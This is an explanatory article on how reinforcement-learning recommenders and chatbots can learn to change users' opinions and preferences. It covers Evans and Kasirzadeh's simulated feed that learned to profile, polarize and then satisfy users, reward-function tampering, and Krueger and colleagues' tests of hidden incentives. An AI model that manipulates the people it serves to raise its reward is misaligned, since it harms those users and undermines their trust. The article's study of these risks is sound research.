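# How AI systems trained by reinforcement learning can change their users' behaviour and preferences

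## How recommenders and chatbots learn from the people who use them

A recommender system is software that selects what a person sees on an online platform, such as the next video, the order of posts in a feed or the products at the top of a page. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language, and nearly all chatbots today use a large language model. Companies train many of these systems on signals from people, such as clicks, viewing time, ratings and return visits, and the training adjusts the system to collect more of those signals. The system can do this by giving people what they already want, or by changing them so that they want what it can easily supply or give their approval more readily. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists and philosophers have argued over whether training leads systems to change people in this way, and over what designers owe users if it does.

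### A news feed with one reader

In a news feed that shows a reader one article at a time, the *state* is the system's record, when it chooses an article, of which articles it has shown her, which ones she opened, and how long she stayed on each. The *action* is the article it shows next. The *reward* is a number the company assigns to her response, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system learns by trial and error. It tries actions, records the rewards, and shifts its policy toward choices that brought a higher total reward.

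In practice, rewards usually combine several signals. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained a music recommender with a reward of 1 for a "like" plus up to 0.1 depending on the share of the track the listener played.

Because rewards arrive over time, the total needs a definition. The usual one is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a celebrity item has a 30 percent chance of a click, after which the reader closes the app. A report on the local council has only a 20 percent chance, but it keeps her reading, with a 20 percent chance of a click at each of the next three steps. If γ is 0, the celebrity item wins by 0.30 to 0.20. If γ is 0.9, the council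 report is worth 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 0.69, and wins easily.

The *optimization horizon* is the number of future steps of reward that training takes into account. A system with a horizon of one step is called *myopic*. As a rule of thumb, a discount factor of γ gives a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten steps for 0.9 and four for 0.75.

### Predicting the next click, and counting later ones

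Engineers train the simplest kind of recommender on past records to estimate the chance that a reader will click on each available article. The feed then shows the article with the highest estimate, without planning ahead. The model has little data on articles that few people have seen.

A *bandit*, named after the slot machine, addresses that gap. It too aims at the immediate reward, but it sometimes shows an article of uncertain appeal to find out whether the reader likes it. A contextual bandit also takes the reader's state into account. Matveev and colleagues describe it as an RL problem with a horizon of one step, in which the context does not depend on the system's earlier actions. The bandit model therefore leaves out any effect that today's feed has on the reader who opens the app tomorrow.

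A full RL recommender drops that assumption. Tomorrow's state depends on today's action, and the training gives today's article credit for tomorrow's clicks.

Industry uses the term "RL" more loosely, so one has to look at a system's reward itself to see how far into the future it extends. OneRec and OxygenREC are two commercial recommenders trained with RL, but according to Matveev and colleagues, the RL step mainly brings the policy into agreement with a separate ranking model and does not optimize long-term reward. By contrast, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a Pinterest method that feeds signals about later behaviour to ranking models that need not use RL. One such signal is a discounted sum of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation within the same session.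 Pinterest now runs the method on its home feed, related items, search and notifications.

### Reinforcement learning in commercial use

The best-known early case is YouTube's recommender, described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018). Its policy picked from millions of videos and was trained with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The policy was one of several programs that proposed videos, and a separate model ranked the combined proposals. A video that the viewer did not click earned no reward, and the training summed rewards over four to ten hours.

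One component of YouTube's recommender, which corrects for the page showing several videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85 percent in a live test, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16 percent. The 0.85 percent gain does not measure the benefit of accounting for later rewards, because the old and new versions used the same reward. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that the YouTube engineers did not isolate what the later rewards contributed. Rawat also describes an RL system at Facebook that decided whether to send or drop a notification. It replaced an ordinary predictor for some notifications and raised user activity.

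*RecoMind* (2025), by Pinterest engineers Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, compares short and long planning horizons more directly, in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. Both policies valued a video by the chance that the viewer would save it. One picked the video with the highest immediate chance, and the other the video with the highest discounted total of these chances over the session, with γ at 0.75. The policy that looked ahead produced 15.81 percent more views of at least ten seconds and 3.69 percent more saves.

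The engineers had trained that policy on simulated viewers whose general interests stayed fixed during a session. The gain therefore probably came more from ordering videos well than from any lasting change in viewers' tastes. Ben Ayed and colleagues add that RL at this scale was still rare.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has used a much longer horizon. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on the entire history of interactions between a viewer and a particular author, with rewards for clicks, longer views, follows and the virtual gifts that viewers send to streamers. They deployed it to 20 percent of users of the Kwai live-stream feed, more than 20 million people, between July and October 2024. Revenue rose by 38.64 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 60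 percent. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, later that year, average watch time rose by 0.131 percent. Their stated aim was to strengthen the "mutual stickiness" of viewer and author, which comes close to rewarding a change in the viewer's attachments.

Small percentage changes matter because the audiences are large. Kuaishou's main feed has more than 400 million daily users, who spend over two hours a day there on average, according to *SWIM* (2026), a paper on a new way of ordering that feed. The new method raised time in the app by 0.351 percent, which is about 25 seconds per person per day, or close to three million hours a day if all users responded the same way. The largest chatbots now have audiences of roughly similar size.

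### How companies tune chatbots

The same terms apply to a chatbot. The state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply, but the source of the reward still has to be specified.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid annotators read two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers use many such judgements to fit a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score r. They choose the scores so that the chance of an annotator preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). This chance is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 73 percent when A scores one point higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score highly.

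Annotators usually work from written guidelines, on prompts that are not about their own problems. A confident wrong answer can still mislead them, but the chatbot's reward does not depend on how its reply affects them afterwards.

Unlike an annotator, a user who rates a chatbot's reply is also the person the reply affects. She knows her own situation better than any annotator could, but she may enjoy hearing that she is right, and she often cannot check the advice before she rates it. OpenAI used such ratings for an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, which it withdrew within days. The length of a conversation does not record the user's opinion of the replies, since a conversation may run long because the help is absorbing or because the chatbot keeps failing to answer. If a company trains on return visits, which come days later, the horizon extends beyond a single conversation, and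 the reward depends on how the chatbot has affected the user's habits and trust in the meantime.

### What can change in a user

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, distinguish effects on behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences. If the news feed shows its reader a run of crime stories, she may click on more of them (behaviour), feel uneasy (mood), come to think that crime is rising (belief), or come to want crime coverage more than she used to (preference). These effects can occur separately. For example, she might click on more crime stories without wanting more crime coverage, because crime is what the feed offers.

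Preference is the hardest of the four to define. Carroll and colleagues treat a user's preferences at a given time as a list of numbers, one for the value of each possible item to that user. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call the term "unconscionably vague" and define it as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking.

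Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report when asked, from *revealed preferences*, which observers infer from people's choices. A reader may say she wants less celebrity news but still open it every evening. Ashton and Franklin note that neither kind of evidence is reliable on its own, because people misreport their preferences and respond to the wording of questions, while choices depend on which options were available. Choices can create preferences as well as express them. Recommenders learn mostly from revealed preferences because clicks are plentiful and cost nothing to collect.

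### Why a log of clicks is not enough

Different causes can produce the same record of clicks. Suppose a reader opens one in ten of the politics articles her feed shows her in January, and four in ten in June. She may always have liked a certain kind of political writing, and the feed has become better at finding it. An election may have caught her interest, so that she would be reading more politics on any feed. Or six months of politics articles may have given her a taste for them.

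A user's click depends on both what she wants and what the feed offers her, but the log contains only the offer and the click. Ashton and Franklin observe that when a system keeps retraining on its own users, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Carroll and colleagues had to assume a formula for how people choose in order to infer preferences from choices. Even a perfect record of a user's changing tastes would not show what those tastes would have been under a different feed.

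The rise in longer views at Pinterest could mean that viewers got better videos or that they formed a stronger habit. To find out which, researchers would have to give similar users different feeds at random and measure something besides engagement. Company experiments usually randomize the feeds but measure only engagement.

Three claims therefore need separate evidence. The first is that content changes people, as newspapers and novels did long before recommenders existed. The second is that the choice of algorithm changes people, so that they end up different under one feed than under another. The third, and the hardest to establish, is that training has taught a system to change people because doing so raises its reward. A randomized trial can show that an algorithm changes its users without establishing the third claim, since the change might be a side effect that training did not reinforce.

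### The first statements of the worry

The most demanding claim, and the one that alarmed early writers, is that a recommender can learn to change its users' opinions or preferences as a means to more engagement later. Later researchers named this *user tampering*. *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) described a social network's feed as an RL problem and argued that, with the technology of the day, it could learn to manipulate users without the operator intending it. The paper cited a program that had learned to win at Atari boxing by trapping its opponent in a corner, and gave the hypothetical example of a feed that sells more energy drinks by disturbing its users' sleep. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for a general audience, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become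 more predictable", and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He described this as already under way, with the resurgence of fascism among its consequences. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage at length and accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave like this. Its author doubted that existing systems did, because making people more predictable is hard, and any gain from it would be too small to detect among random noise and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like.

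## Why changing the user can raise the reward

Behind Russell's warning that a recommender can maximize clicks by changing people is an argument with four premises:

1. What a system shows people affects them.
2. People in some states of mind bring in more reward than people in others.
3. Training searches for whatever behaviour brings in reward.
4. Nothing in the reward counts a change in the user as a cost.

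If all four are true, training will favour content that moves users into the states that yield more reward, for the same reason that it favours well-chosen articles. A system has an *influence incentive* when changing the user would raise its reward, whether or not it has learned to do so.

A recommender can learn to change its users without anyone intending it. Suppose engineers train a system to maximise clicks, and crime stories make a reader uneasy this week, and uneasy readers click more next week. The system has only a record of clicks and a rule for choosing the next article, with no concept of unease. But if training counts next week's clicks, it will credit some of them to the crime stories, and the feed will show more crime. Engineers could build such a feed without considering how it might affect the reader. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over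 Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) cites a 2025 survey which argues that engineers design most recommenders without an explicit model of how users and algorithms influence each other.

### How well the premises hold

Content clearly affects people, but the argument holds only if the effects are strong enough to show up in later clicks. People also listen to friends and other media, which weakens the effect of any one feed. In *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) simulated networks of 20 users who were influenced by both a recommender and one another. Where users had few connections, the recommender shifted the average user's opinion by only 0.5 percent, although it shifted one user's by more than 90 percent. The shifts became much smaller as the number of connections grew.

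It is less obvious that changed users bring in more reward. Russell suggested that they do because they are more predictable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, add that a user's clicks may be easier to predict when she is more emotional, so a feed could gain from posts that stir strong feelings. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes a model in which engagement rises while the diversity of users' preferences falls. These are hypotheses about people, and a modeller can make them true in a model by assuming them. The gain must also make up for the clicks a feed usually loses while it shows people things they do not yet want.

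Training does not always find the strategies that would raise the reward. A myopic system, trained only on near-term reward, gets no credit for later clicks, though whether this removes the incentive to influence users or only hides it is a separate question. YouTube's policy was trained to look only hours ahead, so it would have received no credit for a change in taste that took months to increase the reward. Even with a long horizon, the algorithm has to try the right sequence of recommendations, or something close to it, and then distinguish the gain from the noise in people's behaviour.

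The last premise is true of any reward that consists only of clicks. Such rewards are still common in research. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, a 2026 paper on avoiding filter bubbles, uses clicks as the reward in simulation, but its simulated users can quit if the recommendations lack variety. Because users who quit stop clicking, this reward indirectly penalises changes that drive people away, but it doesn't penalise a change that leaves the user clicking contentedly.

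Mariano and Frasca show what happens when the designer adds an explicit price. A version of their model with one user and one topic is enough to see how it works. Let x be the user's opinion, with 0 as neutral, and u the slant of what the recommender shows her. The reward is

w₁xu − w₂x² − w₃u²

The first term is engagement, which is high when the slant and the opinion point the same way. The second is a penalty on opinions far from neutral, where this user's opinion would have settled without the recommender. The third is a penalty on strongly slanted content. For any given opinion, the best slant is w₁x/(2w₃). Putting that back into the formula gives a reward of

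(w₁²/(4w₃) − w₂)x²

The reward rises as the user becomes more extreme if the bracket is positive, and falls if it is negative. With w₁ at 2 and w₃ at 1, for example, the bracket is negative only if the penalty weight w₂ exceeds 1. When w₂ is zero, as it is in a reward for engagement alone, the bracket is always positive.

Mariano and Frasca prove that a condition of this form guarantees a stable outcome for many users and topics. They also construct cases that don't meet the condition, in which opinions grow without limit. This growth is partly an artefact of their model, in which opinions have no maximum, but the trade-off between the weights would remain if opinions were bounded. A small penalty on changing people may therefore achieve little if the reward for engagement is large.

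### From a recommendation to an opinion to a click

Evans and Kasirzadeh made the argument more exact in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021, revised 2023). They start from the standard model of an RL problem, the *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of the states, actions, rewards and discount factor already described, plus a *transition function*, which gives the probability of each possible next state after an action.

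They then draw the problem as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph that shows which things a system could gain by affecting. Squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events, and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means that one thing affects another. A dashed arrow into a decision means that the system knows whatever the arrow starts from when it decides.

A first version of the diagram includes only the variables in the MDP. The state S₁ is the record of how recent recommendations have performed. A dashed arrow runs from S₁ to the recommendation A₁, because the system consults the record before it chooses. Solid arrows run from S₁ and A₁ to the next state, S₂, which adds the user's response to the record. The reward R₁ depends on S₁ and S₂, because comparing them shows whether the user clicked. The same pattern repeats at every step.

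Evans and Kasirzadeh use the example of two students, Alice and Bob, to show what is missing from the first diagram. Both have just joined a platform and clicked on the same three articles about student politics, so the system has identical records for them. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If the system then recommends an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely than Bob to open it, and the first diagram includes nothing that accounts for this difference.

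The diagram needs another circle at each step for the user's actual preferences, opinions and interests, which Evans and Kasirzadeh write as θ (theta). The system never observes θ. An arrow runs from θ₁ to S₂, because what Alice cares about affects whether she clicks. Another runs from A₁ to θ₂, because what she reads today can affect what she cares about tomorrow. With these arrows in place, the diagram contains the path

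A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂

Today's recommendation changes the user's opinions, her opinions affect how she responds to tomorrow's recommendation, and her response determines tomorrow's reward.

A designer cannot easily remove this path. The arrow from opinions to the record of clicks would disappear only if the system stopped recording how its recommendations performed, and then RL would have no data to plan with. The arrow from recommendations to opinions reflects how people respond to recommendations, which the designer doesn't choose. The diagram doesn't show how strong this effect is or which way it shifts opinions.

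### When a path becomes an incentive

To say when influence is worth something to a system, Evans and Kasirzadeh borrow the idea of an *instrumental control incentive* from Everitt and colleagues. Take a variable X, such as the reader's opinion, and let d be some post that the system could show. Write X_d for the opinion she would have after seeing d, and U for the total reward. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, there is a d for which

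E[U, with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

where E means the expected value. Suppose the best available choice is a political post, which the reader clicks with probability 0.3. If she met the same post with the opinions that a cooking post would have left her with, the probability would be 0.2. Part of the reward therefore comes by way of her opinion, and the incentive exists. The definition excludes mere side effects. If every optimal feed made readers anxious, but anxiety had no influence on their clicks, there would be no such incentive on anxiety.

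Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least one set of probabilities that fits the diagram, so it may be absent under the real probabilities. The diagram also doesn't show how strong the incentive is. The theorem covers single decisions, although one can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

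Evans and Kasirzadeh add a direction. In their terms, a system has an *instrumental goal* to influence something in a particular way if it has an instrumental control incentive on it and that particular influence raises the expected reward. They use this to define user tampering twice over:

- User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences or opinions at some step.
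- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if, in at least one state, it chooses a different action from the one the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

Learnable tampering is an incentive to influence the user. It becomes exploited tampering once training has taught the system to act on that incentive. Evans and Kasirzadeh say that a system can have the incentive without learning to act on it.

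The definition of exploitation is broad. A music service might learn to play an accessible jazz album first because listeners then come to enjoy the difficult ones. It would have no reason to do this if tastes never changed, so it counts as exploiting user tampering, even though few listeners would object. Two training runs can also end in slightly different policies by chance, so a difference in one state is weak evidence of exploitation unless it recurs and has a recognizable pattern.

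### Changing the user and changing the score

RL researchers use the term *reward-function tampering* for a related problem, in which a system gains by altering how its reward function evaluates a state. For example, a feed could rewrite its click counter to count each click twice. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that an advanced system would try to manipulate its objective, or the human who oversees it, to obtain reward. Other work had suggested that manipulating users might also be a form of reward-function tampering.

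Evans and Kasirzadeh disagree. They argue that when a feed polarizes its reader, the reward function does not change, because a click is worth 1 before and after. The feed instead changes the probability that she clicks, which is part of the transition function. They conclude that user tampering is tampering with the environment's transitions, and that remedies for reward-function tampering do not apply to it. They also extend the diagram to rewards that depend on something outside the state, such as reading time. This extension needs a second variable for the user's dispositions, but it keeps the original path through her opinions.

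The distinction between changing the environment and changing the reward function is clear for clicks and less clear for ratings. If a chatbot's reward is the user's rating, a reply that lowers her standards can make her give the same answer a higher score. One could describe this as a change in the environment, because she is part of it, or as a change in the reward function, because she evaluates the answer.

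### A simulated feed that learned to polarize

To find out whether an algorithm would learn to exploit user tampering, Evans and Kasirzadeh built a small simulation. In each episode, a feed makes 30 recommendations to one user. It chooses each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and it earns a reward of 1 for every click. The five types of user start with these probabilities of clicking:

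| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever the feed shows a left-wing or right-wing user a post from the opposing side, the probability that she clicks on her own side's posts goes up:

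new probability = p × old probability, to a maximum of 0.75

Here p is a random number between 1.01 and 1.10, with an average of 1.055. This rule is the only thing in the simulation that changes users, and centrists never change. Evans and Kasirzadeh chose the cap of 0.75 because users who clicked on every post from their own side seemed unrealistic. The rule simplifies the result of a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization.

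The feed does not observe these probabilities. Its state consists of six counts: the number of posts it has shown from each source, and the number the user has clicked from each. Evans and Kasirzadeh trained it by *tabular Q-learning*. This algorithm stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total reward from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. After each recommendation, it revises the estimate:

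Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available there, and α sets the size of the revision. Each estimate depends on the estimate for the next step, so over many episodes the estimates for early posts come to include the value of the late clicks those posts made more likely. The discount factor γ was 0.999, so a click on the last post counted about 97 percent as much as a click on the first.

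Evans and Kasirzadeh used a table because tabular Q-learning provably converges on the best policy. A neural network might have learned a good, harmless policy even if a better one based on tampering existed. A commercial feed would need a neural network because it has far too many states for a table.

After training on users drawn at random from the five types, they ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each type. With left-wing users it went through three phases:

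- **Profiling.** For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it tried centrist and left-wing posts, and the user's response revealed which side she was on.
- **Polarizing.** For roughly the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, even though these users seldom clicked on them.
- **Satisfying.** For the remaining half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click.

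The policy treated right-wing users the same way, with the political sides reversed. Centrist users went through no polarizing phase, and the policy recommended sources to them in proportion to their initial preferences. Because the policy showed opposing posts in bulk to the users they affected, it is hard to explain those posts as something it recommended to everyone.

Evans and Kasirzadeh also tested the policy on four types of user absent from training: extremely left, extremely right, left anti-centrist and right anti-centrist. The same three phases appeared. Repeated training runs produced the same policy, with small variations.

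### What the opposing posts are worth

A simplified calculation, which is not a result from the paper, illustrates why showing people posts they dislike can raise the reward. If the feed has already identified the strong left user as left-wing and shows her 30 left-wing posts, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.4 = 12.

Now suppose that each right-wing post raises her probability of clicking on left-wing posts by 10 percent, the top of the range in the simulation. Showing the first right-wing post loses 0.3 of an expected click at that step, because she clicks on it with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4. But it also raises her probability of clicking on a left-wing post from 0.40 to 0.44, which can add as many as 1.16 expected clicks over the remaining 29 posts. A myopic system would never show the right-wing post, because she is less likely to click on it than on a left-wing one.

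After seven right-wing posts, her probability would be 0.4 × 1.1⁷, or about 0.78, which the cap reduces to 0.75. The total is then

7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95

or about 18 clicks, half as many again as the feed would get by giving her what she wanted from the start.

Ten percent growth is a generous assumption, however, since the average is 5.5 percent. At that average rate, seven opposing posts bring the total to about 14 clicks, and the best plan of this kind, eleven opposing posts followed by 19 aligned ones, gets just under 15. A real feed also has to use some of its recommendations to find out which side the user is on.

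### How much the simulation establishes

Evans and Kasirzadeh explain that they built the polarizing effect into the simulation to test whether an algorithm would use such an effect if one existed. But several details of the simulation make tampering more rewarding than it would probably be with real users. An opposing post hardens the user's views even if she scrolls past it, and the effect never wears off. Users also cannot leave, so when the feed fills a quarter of an episode with unwelcome posts, it loses only the clicks it would otherwise have received in that time.

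The rule also goes beyond the study that inspired it. Bail and colleagues measured political attitudes. The rule adds the assumption that partisans click more often on their own side's posts after their views harden, and all of the extra reward in the simulation depends on this assumption.

The more serious difficulty is that the extra reward appears to be small. Evans and Kasirzadeh compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that recommended at random for the first third of the episode, then stuck to the source with the best record so far. The two earned similar rewards. A rough calculation for the strong left user, at average growth, gives about 12 clicks for either policy. The learned policy loses many clicks while profiling and polarizing the user, before it gains any from the change. The baseline also polarizes its users slightly, because it shows them three or four opposing posts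 by chance.

Evans and Kasirzadeh find this more concerning, because training kept arriving at the tampering policy even though other policies would have done about as well. That is a fair reading, since a thorough optimizer will change users for even a tiny advantage if the change carries no penalty. But the same result supports the Effective Altruism Forum post's doubt about whether gains from changing people would stand out from the noise on a real platform. Tabular Q-learning in a small simulated world can find an advantage that a commercial system would miss.

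Evans and Kasirzadeh define a policy as exploiting user tampering if it differs from the one that training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. They do not report training a feed in such a world, and instead infer exploitation from the sequence of posts and the contrast with centrist users. The inference is persuasive here because a long run of unpopular posts has no other obvious purpose.

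Their conclusions became more cautious. In 2021 they wrote that a media recommender built solely with RL was "necessarily either unsafe, or almost certainly commercially unviable". In the revised version, they urge significant caution in deployment and acknowledge that the simulation contributes less to understanding how tampering would appear in a real setting. They call for simulations with longer episodes, more varied content and more realistic effects on users.

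### Richer simulated users

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis (Sparr, 2022), changed several of these assumptions. Each user has a political belief between −1 and 1. Posts close to her belief pull her toward them, and distant posts push her away. She becomes dissatisfied when she sees posts she does not click, and may leave for good. Sparr trained three systems with a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network. One was rewarded for every click, one only for clicks on far-left or far-right posts, and one only for clicks on moderate posts. Sparr tested them on 1,000 users, alongside random recommendations and a simple rule that sampled each user's tastes, then kept recommending her favourite category.

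| System | Share of posts clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Simple rule | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Reward for any click | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Reward for clicks on extreme posts | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Reward for clicks on moderate posts | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The system rewarded for clicks on extreme posts drove most users to the two ends of the scale. It showed mildly partisan users mild posts first, then extreme ones once they were engaged. It lost about half of the centrists. The system rewarded for any click changed beliefs much less, though it still gathered users around two points, one on the left and one on the right, and no far-right users remained at the end.

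The system in Sparr's simulation could therefore influence users, but doing so did not raise its reward. This is probably because a user's probability of clicking depends on the distance between the post and their belief. A moderate who reads moderate posts clicks about as often as an extremist who reads extreme ones, so the system gains nothing by changing a moderate's beliefs. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, a user who becomes a hardened partisan clicks far more often than before. The two results conflict mainly because changed users bring in more reward in only one of the simulations, and neither simulation can show whether this is true of real people.

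Changing users' preferences can raise the reward and still leave users worse off by their earlier standards. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, an RL recommender trained without any penalty for shifting preferences scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences users held at the time, under its influence, but −0.08 when judged by the preferences they had started with.

More recent work simulates users with language models instead of hand-written rules. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) compares different types of recommender on simulated users that each have a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on what they have seen. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) uses simpler users, which have no memory of earlier posts and view everything the system recommends. With language models, researchers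 don't have to write a formula for how opinions change, but how closely such users resemble people is still an open question. Both simulations compare the effects of different recommenders, which doesn't show whether training teaches a recommender to seek those effects.

Sprenger and colleagues come closer to that question by comparing a recommender that plans ahead with one that does not. In their model, every user gets the same recommendation, and engagement falls as users' opinions get further from it. The short-sighted recommender always shows the average of the users' current opinions. The far-sighted one plans up to 50 steps ahead with perfect knowledge of how opinions will change, which no real system has. Across 1,000 random networks, planning ahead improved engagement only marginally, and the two recommenders shifted opinions by similar amounts.

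The results were different in a network with one radical, whose opinion was fixed at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other five users held opinions between 0.59 and 0.83 and did not listen to him. The far-sighted recommender moved the five toward the radical so that the same recommendation would suit all six. By the model's measure of engagement, it did 57 percent better in the long run than the short-sighted one, and it shifted opinions 24.9 percent more on average. But the short-sighted recommender also moved the five toward the radical, without any planning, because it showed everyone an average opinion that included his.

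## Whether short-sighted training removes the incentive

The natural remedy is to reward a system only for the user's next response. Engineers can set the discount factor γ to 0 or replace RL with an ordinary click predictor. This would have removed the feed's incentive to polarize its users in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation.

Short-sighted training removes the incentive to change users only if it ignores later clicks in practice as well as by design, and if changing users never increases the immediate reward. Neither condition always holds.

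### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training that looks myopic really is. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in the data a learning system receives that is caused by the system's own outputs. If a program learns to predict car crashes from summer data, snow will change the data it receives, but the program did not cause that change. If the program warns drivers and they brake in time, it has changed its own data, in this case desirably.

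A news feed can change its data by shifting its readers' interests or by causing some kinds of reader to leave. Either can raise the feed's score. For example, if moderate readers are hard to predict, the feed's accuracy will improve when they become less moderate or leave. Methods for training predictors usually assume that neither happens and that every new reader comes from the same population.

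Krueger and colleagues describe an incentive in three terms:

- It is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance.
- It is *revealed* if the training method would teach the system that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way.

Suppose a feed would get more clicks next month by making its readers angrier today. The incentive to anger them exists whatever the training method. Training on immediate clicks should hide that incentive from the system. Training that gives credit for next month's clicks reveals it, but the system might still not act on it, because the pattern is too hard to learn or because an easier strategy gets more clicks.

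Evans and Kasirzadeh's "learnable" user tampering corresponds roughly to an incentive that is present, and their "exploited" tampering to one that is pursued. Learnability adds to this distinction because it depends on the training method, not the reward. Two companies could reward their feeds for the same thing, and only one feed might learn to change its readers.

### Two tests for hidden incentives

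It is hard to tell from a complicated system's behaviour whether an incentive is hidden or the system has merely failed to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two problems simple enough that any revealed incentive should show up in behaviour. They call these problems unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code.

In the supervised learning test, a program predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. This lowers the total error over the two steps if that variance is above 0.25, but only a program whose training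 counts the next step benefits. A program fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5.

The RL test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous choice. At each step it cooperates or defects, and it receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

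Defecting earns the program half a point more at the present step, whatever it did last time, but lowers its reward at the next step by a full point. A program that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. With γ at 0, a program should learn to defect.

Cooperation counts as failure here because it represents a feed that gives up clicks today to have a more profitable reader tomorrow, which the designer set γ to 0 to prevent.

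Ordinary training methods passed both tests almost every time. The baseline for the prisoner's dilemma was REINFORCE, the algorithm used to train YouTube's recommendation policy, with the discount factor γ set to 0. Systems failed more often when Krueger and colleagues added a second layer of training around the first.

### How selection among copies revealed the incentive

*Population-based training* tunes a program's settings, such as how fast it learns. Engineers train many copies of the program side by side. At regular intervals the method ranks the copies, overwrites the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth, and slightly alters the settings of all of them. The duplicates include what the best copies have learned as well as their settings.

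In the prisoner's dilemma test, each copy still learned with γ at 0, and the method ranked the copies only by their reward at the last step of each interval. Yet large populations often learned to cooperate. A copy's past cooperation raises its reward at the last step by a full point, so steady cooperators score 0 and steady defectors −1/2, and the method then duplicates the cooperators. Selection among the copies favoured those whose past behaviour had improved their present situation, even though no copy received credit for its future rewards.

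Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative copies. It was also more common with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection. In the supervised test, populations of programs similarly sacrificed immediate accuracy for easier predictions later.

Cooperation emerged even when the interval was a single step, which gave selection the same one-step horizon as the copies. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method also favoured cooperation because of a correlation between steps. A copy that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step, so it tends to have a good score now. In their example, five copies all cooperate. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 and the method duplicates it, but at the next step it earns −1/2 and falls behind the cooperators.

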